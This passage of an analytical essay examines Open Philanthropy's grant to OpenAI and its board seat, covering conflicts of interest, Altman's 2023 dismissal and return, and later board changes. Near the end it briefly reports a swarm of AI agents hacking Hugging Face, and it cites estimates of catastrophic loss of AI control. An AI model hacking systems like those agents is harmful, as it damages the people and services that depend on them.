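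One forum critic declined to call this grant unprincipled but thought the foundation should avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. Otherwise, the critic argued, outsiders have to work out how suspicious each decision is, and they come to trust the institution less.

The defence is that Open Philanthropy wanted a close partnership and could not have judged OpenAI's leaders from their public announcements. Amodei and Christiano knew which of their colleagues took safety seriously and what the laboratory planned to do next. In 2017 very few people understood both modern machine learning and its long-run risks, and many of them worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. If Open Philanthropy had refused advice from anyone with ties to a laboratory, it would have known much less about what it was funding.

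The two readings are compatible, because the same friendships could bring both knowledge and bias. The foundation could have kept its advisers and let someone else make the decision. Tuna had no known tie to OpenAI's staff, so her approval was some protection, although she presumably relied on Karnofsky and his colleagues for the analysis. Readers could not tell from the disclosure whether someone without these ties would have rated OpenAI as highly. For that, they would have needed the comparison with other organisations that Constantin had asked for.

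### A director with family in the company

The ties arguably became a bigger problem after the grant. From 2018 Karnofsky sat on the board that supervised Altman, while Altman was in charge of Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law. Any board vote on Altman's performance or the company's management could affect Karnofsky's relatives.

Karnofsky has written on the Effective Altruism Forum that his wife owns equity in Anthropic and OpenAI. She presumably got the OpenAI equity while she worked there. If OpenAI's lawyers treated her equity as his, the capped-profit company's rule on financial stakes would have barred him from voting on conflicts between profit and the mission, where a safety-minded director was most useful. It is not known whether they did.

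Karnofsky's relatives also took part in quarrels among OpenAI's managers. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a lawyer goes through a memo that Sutskever wrote about Altman in 2023. In it, Sutskever accused Altman of setting Daniela Amodei and Mira Murati, later the chief technology officer, against each other. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the conditions of Dario Amodei, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought the conditions were unfair, though he admitted that he did not know them precisely.

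The quarrel may have reached the board. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's lead founder and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out, and left OpenAI after they failed. The newspaper relied on three unnamed people and put these events in 2021, when Karnofsky was still a director.

If the report is right, Karnofsky's brother-in-law asked OpenAI's board, on which Karnofsky sat, to dismiss the chief executive. Karnofsky would have seemed to favour his family if he supported the request, and withdrawing from the discussion would have left the foundation with no say in one of the most important decisions the board ever faced. It is not known what he did or whether the board voted. But the episode suggests that the ties that helped the foundation enter the partnership could also have stopped him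 from acting on such a decision.

### The departure in 2021

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders included seven former OpenAI leaders. Daniela Amodei became Anthropic's president. By the summer of 2021 the company had raised $124 million from investors including Moskovitz.

Karnofsky resigned that autumn. The stated reason was a potential conflict of interest, because his wife was helping to start a competitor. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber reconstructed the board's history from tax filings and archived web pages. He found no announcement of the resignation and could not establish its exact date, but OpenAI removed Karnofsky's name from its website between October and November.

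Karnofsky had a good reason to leave the board, because his wife could have used what he learned as a director against OpenAI. He seems to have stayed for several months after Anthropic was founded. Boards often handle a conflict temporarily by keeping a director out of certain discussions, but it is not known whether OpenAI's board did so.

Karnofsky's resignation was not unusual for this board, since two other directors later left, citing outside interests. Reid Hoffman stepped down in January 2023, citing his investments, although a reader wrote in a note under Loeber's timeline that Altman forced him out. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman who had joined in May 2021, resigned in July 2023 to run for president.

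The family tie has also made it harder to find out what Karnofsky achieved. He wrote that he had not signed an agreement to avoid criticising OpenAI but was bound by confidentiality. He said that what he learned as a director or as the husband of a former employee "is not mine to freely share".

### Whether the foundation could name a successor

Loeber thought the seat looked permanent, called it "bought-and-paid-for", and inferred that Karnofsky had chosen his successor. The reader disagrees in the note, stating that the arrangement lasted only three years, so Karnofsky might have nominated a successor but could not have forced one on the board. The foundation reportedly confirmed later that it no longer controlled a seat.

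The three-year limit matches the grant's payment schedule. If the limit is correct, the foundation's claim to a board seat expired in the spring of 2020, and Karnofsky served for about another year and a half because the other directors were content to keep him. They would also have been free to choose any replacement when he left, or to leave the seat empty.

Karnofsky had spoken in 2018 as if the seat belonged to Open Philanthropy and he was only its current occupant. That may have been true then, but the foundation seems to have had no lasting right to it. Open Philanthropy could perhaps have negotiated a longer term in late 2017, when OpenAI was short of money. By 2021 OpenAI had Microsoft's backing and little reason to agree to one.

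### Helen Toner joins the board

OpenAI (2021) announced on 8 September 2021 that Helen Toner had joined its board. Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI policy. She had studied China's AI industry and had earlier advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI strategy while at Open Philanthropy. Altman praised her understanding of AI around the world and her emphasis on safety, which he called "critical for our efforts and mission".

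The announcement does not mention Karnofsky. He very likely knew Toner from her time at the foundation, and OpenAI added her to its website at about the time it removed him. One forum commenter had heard that OpenAI intended her to replace him. It is reasonable to guess that he recommended her, but there is no document or testimony to confirm it.

Even if he did, Toner was not Open Philanthropy's representative. She no longer worked there, and she owed her duties as a director to OpenAI. But she and McCauley both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that got most of its money from Open Philanthropy. Loeber thought this made their votes predictable and questioned their independence. He thought D'Angelo had a more direct conflict, because D'Angelo was building a chatbot service that partly competed with OpenAI.

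The foundation had hoped to bring concern for safety into OpenAI's leadership, and people from its circle ended up with two of the board seats. Critics could call the two directors a faction, while supporters could see their presence as a success for the original plan. The two soon had an opportunity to use the board's greatest power, the power to remove the CEO.

### How four directors dismissed Altman

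On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors (Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley) dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They were a majority only because the board had shrunk from nine members at the start of the year. Hoffman, Hurd and Shivon Zilis had left by July, and the remaining six could not agree on replacements.

On a board of nine, the four would have needed a fifth vote. Loeber wrote the next day that the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. One more director could have changed the discussion, but four votes would still have been a majority of seven. Altman's supporters would have needed two more votes to tie.

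If a firm supporter of Altman had held Toner's seat, the vote to fire him would have been tied three to three and he would have kept his job. Willison (2023) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors until his majority was permanent.

In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he had thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed removing her from the board with Altman, and at one point supported the idea. A few weeks after the article appeared, he voted with her to remove Altman.

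Sutskever said he had complained about Altman to the three independent directors, and that one or all of them asked him for screenshots to back up his complaints. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and sent it to them in an email designed to disappear. He said he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would stop the discussions.

Most of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described, and he did not know whether the other directors had followed up his suggestions about whom to interview. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" from the episode. He also called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

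Other testimony supports part of the complaint. At the 2026 trial, Toner and McCauley described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Murati testified by video that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth. The directors were therefore not alone in distrusting him, though this does not settle whether the board should have dismissed him.

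When she resigned from the board, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision to dismiss Altman concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), she also attributed the dismissal to a lack of trust rather than AI safety. The case for the board seat still depended on this kind of supervision, since a director cannot judge a project's risks without reliable information about it.

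The Daily Journal reported Toner's testimony that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. A director's right to see the records is of little use if nobody tells them there is something to look for. Karnofsky had left the board a year before the launch. He may have been better informed when OpenAI was smaller, but in 2017 the foundation could not have been sure that a director would always hear of major decisions in advance.

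### Why the decision lasted only days

The four directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. OpenAI's executives told the board in a meeting that the organisation would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme cases in which she would be right, but was sure this was not one of them.

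Her answer makes some sense, since a charity can in principle serve its mission by closing. But the staff's threat to leave made even closing less useful. According to an automated summary of *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, an article in The Verge, more than 750 employees threatened to resign and join Microsoft. If they had gone, the board would have kept the charity, while the same people built the same kind of AI at a company the board did not control.

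Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board. Its power came from being able to hire OpenAI's staff and pay for their computers. Employees with equity also had reason to fear for its value, although Sutskever denied worrying about his own. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

The directors had few dependable allies. Murati, who had supplied the screenshots, became interim chief executive. According to the same summary, she privately supported the board's initial decision while talking to Altman about his return. The board soon replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outsider. Toner later accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her bring Altman back. Within the week the directors agreed to reinstate him. Of the four who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

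During those few days, the board also discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever said that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it, but he did not know which side had approached the other first. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's and Karnofsky's links to Open Philanthropy and about Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. The questions raised the possibility that these people had acted together against OpenAI. Sutskever said he had heard only speculation that Anthropic had contacted directors, and that the merger was proposed after the dismissal. No public evidence shows that Open Philanthropy had any part in the talks or the dismissal.

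People who followed the episode disagree about whether the board was bound to lose. Some blame the directors' methods. The directors gave the staff almost no explanation, even though the complaints in Sutskever's memo were easy enough to understand, and employees said the lack of explanation was one of their main grievances. The law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board hired to investigate, found that the old board had acted too quickly, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had been within their rights, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

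Others think better methods would not have saved the directors. Altman had helped found OpenAI, shaped its structure and recruited many of its people, so the directors had only as much power as he and the staff were willing to respect. Microsoft could have made its offer even if the board had explained itself well.

The second explanation probably accounts for more. A patient inquiry and a clear statement might have kept some employees on the board's side, perhaps enough to continue. But the directors would still have depended on people who could leave for a rich company that wanted to hire them. The board could accept the departure of Anthropic's founders because only a small part of OpenAI's staff went with them, but it could not accept losing nearly everyone.

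The events of 2023 are mixed evidence on whether a board seat is worth paying for. Directors had real formal power, since a single director's vote decided whether Altman kept his job, at least for a few days. Altman also took the board seriously enough to want Toner gone. But when the directors used their strongest power and fired a popular chief executive, he was reinstated and three of them lost their seats.

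### The board after 2023

In March 2024 Altman returned to the board and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's chief lawyer; and Fidji Simo, head of the delivery company Instacart. None of the three had a known link to Open Philanthropy. Any influence Open Philanthropy still had through people it knew on the board had ended.

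The October 2025 restructuring changed the board's position again. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and kept control of it. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The restructuring also preserved OpenAI's Charter, including the promise to assist a rival.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan for a year and obtained a continuing right to monitor it. They can meet the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their monitoring. A worried director can therefore count on regular contact between the board and officials with legal power over the charity, an arrangement the directors of 2023 did not have. But the restructuring did not remove the pressure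 that defeated those directors, because employees can still leave and the company still needs investors.

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He is a voting director there. The Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined that board too. He also sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs and which governs safety practices across all of OpenAI.

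Christiano had led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He was also an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Because of this conflict, he is to withdraw in his government role from all matters concerning OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models, according to the Foundation's public notice.

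He also has old ties to Open Philanthropy. He has advised it and is married to its researcher Ajeya Cotra. But no one has suggested that the foundation chose him or that he represents it.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explains his decision without mentioning any grant. He estimated the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and warned that these numbers were rough. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if OpenAI "rises to the occasion".

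He also guarded against the endorsement effect that Benjamin Hoffman had feared in Karnofsky's case, writing that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can check. His presence may still reassure readers, but his statement gives them less reason to treat it as an endorsement.

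Christiano's appointment shows that OpenAI will give a seat to someone worried about catastrophe without receiving a $30 million grant. Open Philanthropy might still have needed the grant to get Karnofsky's seat, because Christiano had far more technical experience than Karnofsky, and by 2026 two attorneys general were monitoring OpenAI's governance.

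## How the funder has judged the decision since

Nobody from Open Philanthropy seems to have publicly called the OpenAI grant a mistake, and no review of it by the foundation is known. The available evidence is an interview with Karnofsky and some forum comments. Karnofsky's later remarks about AI companies are also relevant, though he was not discussing the grant.

### Karnofsky's verdict

Karnofsky gave his fullest verdict in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, while he was still the foundation's co-chief executive. The episode came out on 3 January 2023, but he probably recorded it at least two months earlier, because he described Sam Bankman-Fried as a billionaire who wanted to do as much good as possible. He is unlikely to have said that after Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022. If he did record it that early,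 he was judging OpenAI before it released ChatGPT at the end of November.

The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked Karnofsky how he thought about grants that might do harm, and gave OpenAI as an example. Karnofsky did not agree that it was "net negative", but added, "I don't know". He said the foundation had wanted the board seat to help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time in their development". He also said it got the seat "for a few years", which fits the later claim that the arrangement lasted three years.

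Karnofsky agreed with the critics that, all else being equal, faster progress in AI is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he said OpenAI had also done good things and set "important precedents", though he did not name any. He guessed that if OpenAI did not exist, some other company would be doing similar work and would care less about the risks.

Karnofsky did not estimate how much the grant had sped up the development of AGI or how much it had improved safety. In a forum exchange later that year, a defender of the grant suggested some numbers. If the grant made the race to AGI 0.001% faster and made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, the defender wrote, that was "an amazingly good trade". A critic's instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus would do good, but the critic was unsure and open to persuasion. Another participant thought the true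 speed-up was far more than 0.001%. All these figures are guesses, but whether the grant did more good than harm depends heavily on the quantities Karnofsky did not estimate.

Karnofsky's comparison with a substitute company is about whether OpenAI should exist, which the grant did not decide. He acknowledged this, telling Patel that the grant was "a completely different thing" because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He said this had brought benefits but did not list them. The published transcript is garbled where he ranks the grant against the foundation's others, so it is unclear whether he thought it was one of the better ones.

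In the same interview, Karnofsky was wary of people who learn how important AI could be and respond by helping the developer they like best to "race ahead". He presumably did not think the foundation had done this, since it made the grant to gain a voice at OpenAI. But general support helps a laboratory race ahead whatever the funder's reason for giving it, so that motive does not rebut the complaint about speed.

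### What he has said since leaving the foundation

Karnofsky took a leave of absence in 2023 to work on AI risk. That July, he announced that Berger, his co-chief executive since 2021, would run the foundation alone (Karnofsky, 2023, *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*). In 2024, Karnofsky left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He explained that he was no longer much involved in grants and that confusion about this was a problem, especially because he was married to the president of a major AI company. That company had hired him by February 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

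*Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), another 80,000 Hours interview with him, was published a few days after the announcement about Berger. Karnofsky named four ways to reduce the risk from AI: alignment research, safety standards, better information security, and a successful AI laboratory that was also careful. Such a laboratory, he said, could spend its income on safety research and influence regulation. If it built very powerful systems first, it could use them to make later systems safe, whereas a less careful company might use them to build even more powerful ones.

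He also said it could do harm by taking up staff and money that others would have used better, and by leaving everyone "less time to figure out what the hell is going on". He did not want listeners to conclude that they should start an AI laboratory. He had weighed OpenAI in roughly the same way for Patel, but he now gave more attention to the harm.

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether he had become disillusioned with clever corporate structures meant to stop AI companies from putting profit ahead of safety, mentioning OpenAI's. Karnofsky said he was "less positive on it than I was". He recalled that five years earlier he had been "kind of desperate" for something solid to do about AI, and had thought of governance as "hard to reverse and hard to undo". He had since put more weight on the risk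 that unusual structures go wrong in unexpected ways and cause a backlash, though he still did not think they were useless.

Karnofsky's answer did not mention the grant, but five years earlier he was on OpenAI's board. The case for buying a seat early assumed that a laboratory's first choices about governance would last. Karnofsky did not state that assumption in 2018, but in the interview he confirmed that he had held something like it. Three months later, OpenAI finished replacing the company that his board had set up.

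He now preferred safety measures that a company could try out, make cheap, and pass on to its competitors. He was also cautious about sending people to change a company from within. He suggested that out of ten talented people who care about safety, eight or nine should join the most responsible company they can find, and only one or two should join a less responsible company where they are needed more. He had the impression that people who had taken the second path often came away disappointed. He added that if most of the best safety researchers joined the worst companies, companies would have no reason to compete for them by being more careful.

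Karnofsky's later advice was for employees, who lack a director's powers. But the foundation had hoped in 2017 to change OpenAI's culture, and the advice suggests that he had come to think this kind of work was harder than it looked.

He told Wiblin that if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because too many other people wanted to win and would take the money and much of the talent. If he is right, $30 million from one foundation cannot have sped up progress much either. But he was describing 2025, and the argument is weaker for 2017, when fewer rich companies were competing at the frontier.

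Karnofsky also doubted that anyone working on AI could be confident of doing good in the very long run. Wiblin thought some safety projects might have a 60% chance of helping more than they hurt, at least over a few decades. Karnofsky expected that as people learned more, the odds would look more like "50+ε%", barely better than a coin toss, including for his own career. By that standard, he could not be very sure that the OpenAI grant had done more good than harm, even if he still thought it was a good bet.

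### How much weight his word can bear

Karnofsky had reasons to judge the grant kindly, since he probably approved it, he held the board seat, and his wife owned shares in OpenAI. He also had a reason to be critical, because his wife has a position at Anthropic, a competitor that gains if people think badly of OpenAI. He defended OpenAI to Patel despite that interest.

OpenAI and Anthropic both benefit if people accept that those who fear AI should help build it. Karnofsky has argued for a version of that idea since 2023, and from 2025 he did so as an Anthropic employee. His family's financial stake is therefore a stronger reason to doubt his general case for careful laboratories than to doubt his defence of OpenAI.

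Karnofsky apologised on the Effective Altruism Forum for seeming to dismiss his conflict of interest, and wrote that he had not meant to "say it isn't affecting my views". When Wiblin put the family's stake in Anthropic at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars, Karnofsky replied that listeners should think about the incentives of anyone who speaks from inside a company, and said, "You shouldn't trust them". He also said he had never cared about money. In 2023 he had reported that his wife had made a pledge, not legally binding, to give 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, and that she had pledged none of her OpenAI shares.

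Confidentiality makes the funder's view of the grant harder to assess than bias does, because readers can allow for a speaker's interests when they judge his argument but cannot check benefits he does not describe.

Karnofsky told Patel that he expected most of his bets to "fail embarrassingly", so he could easily have counted OpenAI among the failures. He did not, which is some evidence that he believed what he said, at least in 2022. But it is easier to admit that a grant achieved nothing than that it made a catastrophe more likely.

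### Moskovitz, Cotra and Berger

Moskovitz also sits on the foundation's board, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz*. His 2023 comments on the grant read as his own opinion, since he did not claim to speak for the organisation. Karnofsky treated faster AI as a real harm that other things might outweigh, while Moskovitz denied that the grant had sped up AI at all. In Moskovitz's view, almost any useful influence from the board seat would have made the grant worthwhile, but he did not call it a success.

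He too had invested in a competitor by then, backing Anthropic in 2021. That investment gave him no reason to flatter OpenAI, but it shows that he was still willing to fund an AI lab four years after the grant.

Moskovitz has also praised Karnofsky's influence on his giving as a whole. He wrote that other advisers probably would not have mentioned AI or farm animal welfare, and that without Karnofsky he and Tuna would not have had "nearly the same level of impact". The tribute does not mention OpenAI, but he clearly did not regret following Karnofsky into AI.

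Ajeya Cotra's favourable view of the seat is known only from someone else's recollection. Her husband, Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI for most of Karnofsky's time as a director, so she may have known more than most people about what the seat achieved, but she was not a detached observer.

Neither Berger nor Tuna appears to have publicly judged the grant. A verdict from either would be valuable, especially from Tuna, because she had no known tie to OpenAI's staff. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Berger was "a bit skeptical" of Open Philanthropy's interest in AI when he arrived. He has run the organisation since 2023, so he could also order a review of the grant.

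### What a review could cover

None of these people has said publicly what the foundation should have done differently, but outsiders have. After the events of November 2023, one forum commenter argued that the grant itself might still have been reasonable, but that losing the seat "killed all value of this deal". The commenter was surprised that the foundation had not tried harder to keep it. But if the foundation's right to the seat lasted only three years, it could not have decided alone to keep it.

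Another commenter objected to people blaming Karnofsky personally. Software engineers often write a "blameless postmortem" after a failure, which identifies the causes without accusing anyone. The commenter thought a big mistake with OpenAI would deserve similar treatment, because investigators learn more when the people involved cooperate. In this case they would need the cooperation of Karnofsky, who owes OpenAI confidentiality and works for its competitor.

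But the foundation could review its own side of the partnership without revealing OpenAI's secrets. It could publish what it had expected the seat to achieve, how many hours Karnofsky spent on it, and whether anyone without ties to OpenAI's staff had checked his judgement. It could also say whether OpenAI passed the test he described in 2018 for renewing the grant. Outsiders could then compare the foundation's hopes with its later assessment, though this would not prove that a director had changed OpenAI's decisions. Publishing this information would also partly address Sarah Constantin's complaint that nobody could check a grant of this kind.

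### Board seats since OpenAI

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have bought a board seat at another laboratory, but Luke Muehlhauser, who led its work on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors in 2023. Two of the others, Dario and Daniela Amodei, were Karnofsky's relatives. It is not publicly known how Muehlhauser got the seat. There is no sign that the foundation paid for it with a grant, though Moskovitz had invested in the company.

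In 2024 Anthropic announced that Muehlhauser had decided to step down from its board "to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy". He explained that being a director conflicted with the foundation's work on AI policy. A funder that argues for regulating AI companies looks less independent if one of its staff helps govern one. Some forum commenters thought he had made the wrong choice because the board seat was more important than his job, and one thought the foundation could easily have found someone with similar beliefs to replace him.

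The funder might not have kept Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board anyway, because it was due to pass to the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust that July. Anthropic had given a growing share of its board appointments to the Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. By 2026 the Trust had appointed a majority of the seven directors Anthropic listed, and none of the seven worked for the funder.

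The funder still has access to OpenAI through groups it funds. It helped start Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and still funds it. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Smith reports that Redwood was one of two main organisations OpenAI brought in afterwards. Redwood has no vote at OpenAI and depends on the company to invite it in, but it can give advice without having a director's duty of loyalty to the company.
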